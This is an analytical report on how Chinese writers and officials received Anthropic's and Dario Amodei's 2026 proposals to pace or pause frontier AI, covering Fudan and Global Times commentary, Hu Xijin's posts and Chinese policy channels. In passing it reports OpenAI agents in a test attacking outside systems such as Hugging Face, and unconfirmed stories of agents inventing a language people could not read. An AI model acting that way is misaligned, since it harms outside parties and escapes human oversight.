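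By September 2026, many Chinese writers no longer took Anthropic's warnings at face value. Amodei published his proposal for slowing AI down on 12 September. Two days later, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed the proposal's passages on China to commercial motives. On 18 September, a business journalist wrote in 钛媒体's *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic") that the company's "AI safety" looked more and more like a business.

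## How calls for both countries to slow down are read

In May 2026 Anthropic argued for keeping China behind, which didn't require Beijing's agreement. Three weeks later, in *When AI Builds Itself*, dated 4 June, the company argued that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and that the leading laboratories in several countries should be able to slow down together. This proposal did need Chinese agreement, and it asked every laboratory to stop on the same terms. Amodei made a similar appeal under his own name in September, but he combined it with tighter restrictions on China and intended it to keep America ahead.

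### A Shanghai reading of the June proposal

Five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre published a long analysis of the June report on 17 June. The analysis is in English but ends with a link to an original on WeChat, so the centre probably wrote it for Chinese readers as well as foreign ones.

The researchers cite Anthropic's evidence. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. The longest tasks that the best models could complete in half of their attempts had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours. The researchers also include Anthropic's caveat that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity.

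The researchers also include the conditions Anthropic attached. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve little, so well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop together, and each would need a way to check on the others. The researchers conclude that both the United States and China would have to take part.

They overstate the proposal in one respect. Their title describes Anthropic as "calling for a pause", and they treat its release of two new models on 9 June as a contradiction. But in the sentence they quote, Anthropic asks for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Jack Clark, one of its founders, had told the BBC that the industry had an accelerator and no brake. A company can want the option to pause without wanting to pause now, though one that keeps speeding up development in the meantime will have trouble convincing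 others.

The Fudan researchers' objections about verification are the most useful part of their analysis. A missile silo is hard to hide, they argue, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. No independent body exists to check a pause. Anthropic had conceded that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons, but it was encouraged by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which Washington and Moscow scrapped a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. The researchers reply that missiles changed slowly, while AI companies replace their models every few weeks or months, so several generations could be released before diplomats agreed on a text.

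The researchers are right that algorithms are easy to hide and that a treaty naming particular models would soon be out of date. But the largest training runs are harder to conceal, and the whole theory of MAIM's supporters relies on the biggest data centres being detectable by their size and heat. The researchers also object that no pause could cover thousands of start-ups and open-source groups. A pause wouldn't have to cover them at first, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model.

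The commercial objection is mostly about timing. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion a week before it filed confidentially for a share sale on 1 June, and it published its report three days after filing. The researchers point out that the figures Anthropic presents as a warning also serve as advertising for its product. They add that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. The letter has since gathered more than 30,000 signatures.

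The timing is suggestive, but a company about to sell shares also has a reason not to tell investors that it may need to stop building its product. Amodei answered the point about 2023 in his September essay, writing that the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra months. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. His answer is reasonable, though his company had spent those years catching up with OpenAI.

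The researchers argue that no major state will limit its own work on a technology it considers vital to its security, and that states could use a company-led pause to compete with each other. They doubt that a company whose engineers help American intelligence with offensive cyber operations can lead a global effort. They end with a joke about the 12 June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, suggesting that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the pause proposal closely and decided to act before it was too late.

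The analysis contains little about China, even though the plan it examines needs China's cooperation. The researchers never discuss whether Chinese laboratories should slow down, what Beijing might ask for in return, or which inspections it could accept. Nearly all the critics they quote are Western. Two of them, the AI scientists Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, thought Anthropic had exaggerated how close self-improvement was. That doubt looked weaker by September, when several laboratories were describing the beginnings of self-improvement in their own work. The researchers read the proposal carefully and found it impractical and self-interested, but they didn't treat it as an attack. In this report's terms, they came close to reading the proposal as noise.

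### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei's appeal, an essay published on 12 September, came during an American argument about AI safety. Four days earlier, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traces the week's debate to Coxon's announcement, which was viewed 172 million times.

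In January, Amodei called a substantial slowdown in AI "fundamentally untenable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and he feared it could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, during a test. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He believes that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if laboratories used it to study and correct their models.

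His plan has three steps, though he does not insist on their order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

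Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, not a halt. He wants the laboratories to gain that time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) ("Whether or not AI hits the brakes, China has to be dragged into it") reports his reasoning that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if America held back its own AI in the mistaken belief that China would do the same. He therefore wants strict verification of any agreement and a slowdown that protects the lead of America and its allies, at least in the near future.

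Amodei also wants to slow China down without its agreement. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He asks for action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. He would also restrict distillation and guard model weights against theft. Global Times quotes him as writing that these measures, done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The newspaper also reports that he mentions China 12 times and accepts that a global slowdown will need China's cooperation.

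A Chinese official who read these passages together would find that China is expected to slow down, submit to checks and fall further behind. In return, China would face a smaller risk of a disaster that could hurt everyone. That is a large benefit to someone who believes such a disaster could happen, but many Chinese advisers don't expect AI that could cause one soon.

### Three days in September

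Soon after the essay appeared, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported some form of slowdown or closer supervision. On 13 September Amodei told CBS that everyone should eventually agree on a speed limit for AI. He didn't know whether this was possible, because getting ahead brought such a great military advantage, but he thought it was worth trying. Trump rejected a slowdown the same day, arguing that America was ahead of China and that whoever won in AI would win overall.

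Chinese readers could follow most of this on Guancha by Monday afternoon. By then, the American government had turned down the cooperative half of Amodei's plan, while the plan's restrictions on China resembled measures Washington was already using. A Chinese analyst therefore had good reason to discount the offer of cooperation and take the restrictions seriously, whatever Amodei intended.

By then a harsher response was already circulating. On Sunday afternoon, *Beijing Daily*'s account on the portal Sina carried a short Global Times commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). It first compares Amodei's appeal to a campaign against 内卷, exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. Beijing has run such a campaign in its own industries, so the comparison would normally be a compliment. But the commentary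 then argues that the appeal, read closely, is a plan to contain China.

The commentary describes that plan fairly. America would first widen the gap by cutting China off from technology it needs, then seek conditional talks about slowing down together. Guancha had played down Jacob Stokes's offer of diplomacy, but this author tells readers about the proposed talks and argues that the restrictions make them worthless. The author also accepts that AI could escape control and that this is a problem for all of humanity.

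The author doesn't mention the commitment on outside evaluators, the one step that Anthropic had promised to take unilaterally. The author also accuses Amodei of wanting to shut China out of global AI governance, but Amodei says in the essay that China has to be part of any global arrangement. The author argues that controlling the pace of AI would be meaningless without China because China supplies so much of the world's AI, and Amodei also thinks a global slowdown needs China.

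The label "Cold War" is fair, though it need not be an insult, since the Cold War included treaties as well as embargoes. Radio France Internationale's Chinese service reported that Amodei had proposed talks with China similar to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to cap some of their nuclear weapons. But those talks succeeded after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and Amodei wants to negotiate from a growing lead. A Chinese-language site hostile to Beijing read the plan much as Global Times did. It reposted the report and claimed in the headline that he was out to destroy Beijing.

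On Monday 14 September Global Times published a longer report in English, quoting three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called Amodei's remarks on China hostile and groundless, and said he contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and has worked with Amodei, said that once people believe a technology will decide the future of nations, the company that makes it becomes "strategic infrastructure", its value rises, and newcomers find it harder to compete.

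Liu said that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously, but he objected that Amodei had combined safety, national security, industrial competition and profit in a single argument, so readers who accept one part are asked to accept the rest. A Chinese scientist who wants stronger safeguards might well share this objection.

Much of the rest of the report consists of American and British criticism. The newspaper quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. It also says The Atlantic raised similar questions, although the lines it quotes report the views of sceptics and supporters of faster development rather than the magazine's own. Fudan's researchers had also borrowed from Western critics in June. American commentary on such a text can reach Chinese readers along with the text and give them ready-made reasons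 to doubt it.

The foreign ministry was milder. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun also warned against confrontation and "vicious competition", and called on everyone to promote the open and inclusive development of AI. In the quoted remarks, Guo doesn't name Amodei or reject a slowdown, which leaves Beijing free to discuss one later. Guancha also quoted another spokesperson, Mao Ning, who had objected to attacks and smears on China. But Mao spoke on 11 September, the day before the essay came out, so the remark can't have been a response to it.

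Stan reports a stronger official statement from the commerce ministry, which called the essay "further proof" that America was seeking technological hegemony in AI. She comments that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xinhua and Guancha quoted only the foreign ministry, so the commerce ministry's reported statement needs some caution. If the ministry did say it, part of the Chinese government drew official conclusions from a private essay within two days, just after Trump had publicly disagreed with the essay.

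Some people in America were suspicious of Amodei too. The journalist Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, also accused him of agitating for an AI cold war, and noted that he had told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that companies which really thought their models dangerous could slow down by themselves. NetEase carried a similar accusation of hypocrisy in the headline *美国AI大佬一边加速，一边呼吁“AI要降速”* (2026) ("US AI bosses speed up while calling for AI to slow down").

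### Hu Xijin grants the motive

Hu Xijin wrote on Sunday that American AI leaders were trying to set everyone else's pace. The next day he published a second post, *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) ("Amodei wants to turn the AI frontier slowdown into a cage for China's AI development"). He began by saying that he respected the people in technology circles who followed Amodei's line of thought and saw his appeal as an effort to protect humanity. He conceded that he too believed Amodei wanted to remove the risk.

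Hu even explains why the risk is real. He says that American laboratories' computing power is growing faster than their ability to control what they build, and that Anthropic has moved fastest with agents, whose dangers grow at least as quickly as their usefulness. He repeats a story about agents that founded a religion and tried to invent a language people couldn't read, though he adds that not all such stories have been officially confirmed. He also knows several people who use or plan to use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. Nearly all of them keep it on a separate computer because they fear it will steal their bank passwords.

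Hu objects that Amodei wants a slowdown to hold back Chinese models as well as to make AI safer. Hu describes those models as only three to six months behind and far cheaper. In his account, Amodei can't hold them back himself and so has to mobilise the American government. Hu thinks geopolitics is still much more powerful than AI, and that Washington will use a slowdown for its own purposes, whatever Amodei intended. He calls Amodei obsessed with geopolitics and tells readers never to lower their guard.

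Hu reads the calls to slow down as a threat, even though he accepts much of the argument about safety. If agents are dangerous enough for his acquaintances to quarantine them, Chinese companies that build agents have the same problem, but he doesn't say what they should do about it. He treats loss of control as something that happens in American laboratories. He also rejects as nonsense the claim that China's open models are more likely to escape control because anyone can modify them, but he doesn't explain why it is wrong. The claim deserves an answer, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

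### Who welcomed the idea

The best evidence that anyone in China welcomed Amodei's appeal comes from a critic, Hu, who concedes that friends of his "follow the line of thought" of the essay. He doesn't name them or say how many there are, and they may agree with its account of the danger without wanting China to sign anything. But he had no reason to invent them, since he was warning readers against a view he thought respectable people held.

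In June, the technology outlet TMTPost had already published a complete translation of an earlier policy essay by Amodei, *Anthropic 万字 AI 治理长文* (2026) ("Anthropic's 10,000-character essay on AI governance"), with a headline that mentioned global cooperation. The introduction called him an executive with a strong sense of responsibility. It then said that he was, in effect, trying to bring about an unprecedented transfer of power, and that Silicon Valley's elite was rewriting the rules of human society. TMTPost ran the article on Anthropic's "evil" three months later.

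Chinese engineers had practical reasons to respond without enthusiasm. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek had seen no point in slowing down alone, and laboratories that follow American work want American laboratories to keep moving. To support Amodei openly, a scientist who agreed with him about safety would have to praise a text in which he asks Washington to hold China back. Some may have preferred to argue for a slowdown without mentioning him, or to keep quiet, so the scarcity of public support is weaker evidence of private opinion than it might seem.

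### How much one paragraph can change a reader's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the restrictions did so much damage. Suppose a Chinese reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an American author wants both countries to hold back and a 70% chance that the author wants only China held back. The author can publish a call to slow down either alone or combined with chip controls. The middle columns of the table give the reader's guess at how likely each kind of author is to publish each version.

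| Text | Author wants mutual restraint | Author wants China held back | Chance of mutual restraint after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call to slow down | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Call joined to chip controls | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12.5% |

By Bayes' rule, the figure in the first row is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 0.24 / 0.52. In the second row it is 0.06 / 0.48. The ratio between the two middle columns determines how far the reader's odds move. Someone who wants mutual restraint is twice as likely to write a plain call as someone who wants China held back, so a plain call doubles the odds that the author wants mutual restraint, from 3:7 to 6:7. Someone who wants China held back is three times as likely to write a call that includes the controls, so that call lowers the odds from 3:7 to 1:7 and leaves the reader more suspicious than before opening the essay.

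Even after reading the plain call, this reader thinks the author probably wants China held back. This fits the Fudan analysis, which looked for the commercial and strategic interest behind a proposal even though its terms were equal. A very suspicious reader who starts at 5% would reach only about 10%.

The result depends heavily on the guess of 0.2. Amodei was writing mainly for Americans, and an American who says nothing about staying ahead of China can expect Washington to ignore him. Someone who sincerely wanted mutual restraint might therefore call for chip controls to get a hearing. If the reader puts the probability of that at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the call for chip controls lowers the estimate only from 30% to 26%. An informed reader may learn more about American politics than about Amodei from the passage that looks most hostile in Beijing. Irene Zhang observes that Beijing's analysts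 often miss Americans' convictions, which suggests that few readers would make this allowance.

Hu's post shows a deeper problem with the model, which assumes the author has only one of two motives. Any evidence of hostility must then count against the author's sincerity, but Hu thinks both motives are real. Suppose instead that the reader assigns a 15% probability to the author wanting only mutual restraint, 50% to worrying about safety and also wanting to hold China back, and 35% to caring only about holding China back. Suppose also that these three types of author would publish the call with controls with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.5. After reading it, the reader's confidence that the author is sincere about safety rises from 65% to 72%, and confidence that the author wants to hold China back rises from 85% to 99%.

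That is roughly Hu's position, and more evidence of Amodei's sincerity wouldn't change it. A reader like Hu needs to know whether Amodei would give up the slowdown or the American lead if he couldn't have both. Amodei has largely answered this, since he wants a slowdown only as far as it leaves America ahead.

### Whether a slowdown needs the controls

Amodei defends the chip controls by arguing that they make a slowdown possible. A country that slows down alone can lose its lead. If American laboratories started six months ahead, the top of the range Hu gives, and worked at half speed for two years, they would make 12 months' worth of full-speed progress and have an extra year for safety. Chinese laboratories working at full speed would make 24 months' worth and finish six months ahead. Chinese laboratories would have to slow by a quarter for the two sides to finish level, and by half to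 leave the gap unchanged. A verified agreement could achieve that. Without one, chip controls are among the few ways an American government might try to slow them.

This is a serious argument, and Xiang's charge of contradiction doesn't answer it. Someone can consistently want everyone to slow down eventually and want the careful side to stay ahead until they agree. The blogger Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks Amodei better questions: what it means to lead in AI, on which abilities and for how long, and how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China reacted by racing harder or hiding its work, the controls could gain Americans less time than intended.

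The arithmetic also depends on Chinese laboratories advancing just as fast without American work to copy. Tencent's Yao Shunyu has described copying as a Chinese strength, so a slower America might slow China a little without any new controls. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread what Beijing can do. The missile gap was the mistaken American belief, in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, America could safely make a plainer offer. Hu's boast that China is three to six months behind supports the opposite view. Chinese writers who stress how close their country has come give Americans a reason to tighten the controls.

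Another defence is that pressure could lead China to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) assumes, as Hu would, that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", and to give that up in return for a deal in which both countries pace their AI development. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, calls an agreement extremely unlikely at present but thinks American steps could make one more likely later.

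Pressure works as a bargaining tool only if the other side can end it by agreeing. The INF Treaty is again a useful precedent. In 1979 NATO announced that it would station new missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about them. The missiles arrived, Moscow walked out of the talks and later came back, and the treaty removed the missiles on both sides. Salib's threat meets this condition, because a deal would make throttling unnecessary. But Amodei, at least in the terms that reached Chinese readers, presents his controls as a way to widen the American lead, so a Chinese negotiator who offered a verified slowdown would have no assurance of getting chips in return.

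### The steps of 30 November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes that a law on frontier AI might include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the general pace of development. Anthropic had by then begun working with outside evaluators, as promised, and had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. On the same day as Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only as safeguards improve.

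It is still unclear how Chinese writers have received these steps. In principle, the steps answer some earlier complaints. Fudan's researchers had said that Anthropic was vague about slowing its own work, and Sacks had said that worried companies could simply slow down. A delay gives rivals time to catch up, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity about safety than another essay would be.

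The six-week delay is much weaker evidence about Amodei's motives toward China. An author who wanted only to hold China back would have little reason to delay an American model, but one who wanted both safety and a lasting American lead might well accept six weeks if the lead was large enough. Hu had already granted that Amodei wanted to make AI safer, and he learns nothing new about the other motive from the delay. Chinese readers may find it easier to consider OpenAI's limits on their merits, since by Hu's account Altman had not publicly attacked China's open models. But a ceiling on the most capable systems would restrict the leader first, and a Chinese company some months behind could reach it later without having slowed down. American officials would probably want to fix that problem before they agreed to a ceiling.

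Amodei also described his China policy more firmly in November than in September. His third step is now for the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments announced around Xi's visit, but writes that pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first. A Chinese reader who remembered the June report, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, could reasonably ask which position the company would support in a negotiation.

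## Whether any of this writing reaches Chinese policy

The hotline that Amodei welcomed in November came out of government talks, and nobody has shown that an American essay contributed to it. Knowing how ideas get into Chinese policy makes it easier to judge whether strategy texts affect what Beijing does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has studied this by breaking finished Chinese AI rules into parts and tracing each part back to the people who first proposed it.

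### How an idea becomes policy

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a four-layer "policy funnel". It starts with an event, such as a new technology or a public scandal, that gives the government a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials understand the problem and rule out some remedies. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks debate the rest in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Ministries and Party bodies then write the rules. In practice, ideas move back and forth between these layers. Xi sets the general direction, but Sheehan found no sign that he had worked on the details of the early AI rules.

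Companies and journalists can influence Chinese regulation before a ministry decides. When officials began to worry about deepfakes, Tencent promoted a milder term, 深度合成 ("deep synthesis"), which became the official name in the 2022 regulation. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms exploited riders and put them in danger. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for such workers to their rules on recommendation algorithms.

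Foreign ideas usually enter Chinese policymaking through public and expert discussion. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found that Chinese academics, journalists, companies and even state media studied New York City's rules on algorithmic transparency and a deepfake video by BuzzFeed. Think tanks then draw lessons for China. Two of the most influential are a research academy under the industry ministry and Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), drafts China's AI rules, often with experts from such think tanks, and persuades other ministries to sign them.

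A Western strategy text would therefore have three stages to pass.

| Stage | What would show that a text had passed it | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars, journalists and company researchers digest it | They discuss it by name, with its argument intact | A state-backed think tank discussed MAIM, and Fudan's researchers analysed Anthropic's June report |
| Think tanks and advisers refine it | They turn one of its distinctive ideas into advice for Chinese officials | None |
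| Ministries and leaders decide | That idea appears in a rule, a speech or a negotiating position | Objections to Amodei, but no borrowed idea |

An idea has to be distinctive to be traced to its source. "Deep synthesis" is easy to trace because hardly anyone used the term before Tencent did. "Loss of control" is nearly useless as a clue because scientists and UN officials use it too. If a Chinese ministry offered to leave American data centres alone as long as nobody made a bid for dominance, MAIM would be the obvious source.

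An essay can also draw officials' attention because they oppose it. In August the Yuyuantantian account cited an essay by Amodei while setting out terms for government talks, and in September the commerce ministry reportedly condemned his call for a slowdown. These are the closest any of the strategy texts has visibly come to Chinese policy, and the account and the ministry both used the text as evidence against the United States.

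Sheehan's account is also of limited use here because he based it on rules for online content, which Chinese scholars can debate fairly freely. He notes that there is less room for public debate on more sensitive subjects. If a think tank had turned MAIM into advice for the military, outsiders would probably not see it, so the empty cell in the table is better evidence about safety rules than about deterrence.

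### Official texts beside strategy texts

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang made his remark about "unrestrained international competition" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. *Situational Awareness* was the only main strategy text published by then. About a week before the remark, the outgoing Biden administration had announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and those limits are a more likely target than the race Aschenbrenner describes.

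Ding also compared safety measures to a car's brakes, which a driver needs to accelerate with confidence. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, used the same image before the May 2026 summit, urging both sides to "check brakes before setting off". Ding had used it more than a year before Anthropic's June report, so Chinese officials probably did not borrow it from Anthropic's Jack Clark, who complained that the AI industry has an accelerator and no brake.

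The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is more likely to have been influenced by this writing because it came out in September 2025, five months after *AI 2027* and six after MAIM. Two bodies under the CAC released it, including TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Contributors came from laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework isn't binding, but TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the first version.

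Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found much more about catastrophic risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 than in the 2024 version. The drafters wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages, and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. They worried that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such material out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought one of the most important changes was that existential risks had entered policy discussions.

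Western strategy texts describe the same dangers, but the framework's remedies are technical and regulatory. Sheehan and Singer don't report anything in it about a race, a decisive lead or sabotage, and they don't think it prepares for any particular international agreement. The framework's first version, which came out seven months before *AI 2027*, already had a short passage on AI that might one day copy itself and try to take control from people.

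Sheehan recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that he had asked some of the people involved what the new material on safety meant. They told him that safety was on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about it. This may be the most encouraging evidence for anyone who hopes to influence Beijing from abroad, since people who are undecided have some reason to read widely.

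The framework also shows how much the source of a warning matters. It said that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". A year later, Hu Xijin, writing about Amodei, dismissed a related claim about China's open models as nonsense.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, covered it on 23 September in the same brief as the proposal to pace the frontier. Amodei's essay was 11 days old by then, and a framework that so many institutions have to agree on takes far longer to write. Both earlier versions had also come out in September, so the date needs no special explanation. On 10 September, two days before the essay, Concordia had already reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

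Anthropic's June report could have influenced late drafts of version 3.0. But a passage on self-improving AI would not be enough to show this, because Chinese companies and researchers were also discussing it. A passage on the option of a pause that laboratories in several countries could verify would match the report more closely.

Xi Jinping gave his most detailed speech on AI to date at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) translates and explains it almost line by line. Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control". Sheehan traces the official Chinese wording to ethical norms from 2021, by a committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Xi adopted the wording in his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. It therefore predates *Situational Awareness* by about three years.

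The end of the speech is harder to trace. Xi spoke of AI's "staggering speed" and the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change. Sheehan found this much stronger than the usual official language and took it as a hint that Beijing might change course if the technology did. But he cautioned that "loss of control" can mean a factory system going wrong or the state losing control of technology, as well as humanity losing control of AI.

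Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* had come out six weeks earlier, early enough to have influenced what Xi said. But Xi didn't mention AGI, superintelligence, a race or a slowdown. He encouraged open-source AI and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. He also objected to countries that put their own security above that of others. That could be a reply to Anthropic's case for keeping China behind, but it applies equally well to the chip controls, and Xi had made a similar complaint in 2023.

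### What Chinese experts would accept

Official speeches are vague about what China might agree to, but experts can be more specific. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia's AI Safety in China, summarises four pieces from the days around Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Three are by university researchers, and the fourth is an essay from CICIR, the security think tank where Li Yan works.

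| Source | Would accept | Would refuse, or thinks unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | Exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, a shared vocabulary, a channel for AI incidents | A sweeping framework for cooperation; talk of an "AI race" |
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | Detailed red lines on AI in nuclear command, later extended to other nuclear powers; joint work on risks such as runaway agents | A total ban on AI in nuclear command systems |
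| Cai Cuihong, Fudan | Reciprocal exchanges on incidents and testing methods; early warning | Reviews designed by Washington alone; restrictions on open models or cloud services in the name of security; a closed club of AI powers |
| CICIR essay | China and the United States leading the world towards a system of governance | Nothing that Concordia reports |

These conditions provide a test for the American proposals. Cai would probably reject Amodei's plan even without the chip controls, because democratic countries would agree on safety standards before approaching China. The verified slowdown in *Plan A* treats both countries more equally, but it would need the kind of sweeping framework that Xiao considers unrealistic. Sun's search for red lines that both sides can accept partly resembles MAIM's advice that states explain what would provoke them. But Sun wants to keep people in charge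 of nuclear weapons, and doesn't propose threatening anyone's data centres.

In Concordia's summaries, none of the four pieces proposes slowing AI development. They appeared between 11 and 14 May, when both governments wanted the summit to succeed, so recommending talks was safe. Concordia also looks for writers who care about safety. The sample therefore shows the more cooperative end of Chinese opinion, and even these experts asked for narrow, practical steps.

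Xiao is the expert who told Global Times in September that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese models. A Chinese scholar can distrust an American essay and still want the two governments to discuss the danger it describes.

CICIR's essay goes furthest in describing the danger, warning that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead a response. The essay cites the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio with advisers from many countries, and gives Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI is advancing. Concordia mentions no strategy text among the essay's sources.

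This suggests that scientific assessments and demonstrated abilities may have more influence in Beijing than strategy essays. A state think tank can cite Bengio's report without embarrassment because it contains no call to defeat the Communist Party. Anthropic may have influenced Chinese thinking more by building Mythos than by writing *2028*, since a security analyst has to deal with a model that finds software flaws, whatever its maker's motives.

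A single essay can't establish this, however, because its footnotes may not list everything CICIR's researchers read. They may have read Amodei and Aschenbrenner closely but cited sources that were easier to quote.

Li Yan's autumn 2025 interview shows how fear of AI and distrust of Washington can go together. She warned that people might lose control of AI systems that learn by themselves, and noted that the UN secretary-general had compared this danger to pandemics. She also feared strategic misjudgment, in which uncertainty about technology leads the great powers into a confrontation they can't stop. AI Safety in China reports that she saw effective crisis management as the way to prevent this.

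In the same interview, Li accused the United States of planning for "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to influence how people think, and of using ideologically slanted AI models for it. She contrasted American deregulation and exclusive alliances with China's pursuit of self-reliance and open cooperation. Li would probably welcome a hotline, but not a slowdown that preserved an American lead. Her fear of misjudgment is close to the concern in the MAIM paper, but she bases it on relations between states and doesn't assume, as the paper does, that superintelligence would be decisive.

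### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two presidents agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI then stopped for two years. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing had at first given the subject a "cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. He said it became willing to talk when it saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

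When Xi met Trump in the autumn of 2025 he spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" on AI, but the American side didn't acknowledge that AI had come up. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to government talks. At the Beijing summit in May the presidents agreed to such talks, as the foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to keep powerful models from terrorists and other non-state groups. Fudan University (2026) said that the summit had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

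Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The newspaper Sing Tao Daily reported Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline and wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control. At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi approved a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

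In a speech on 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, however, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

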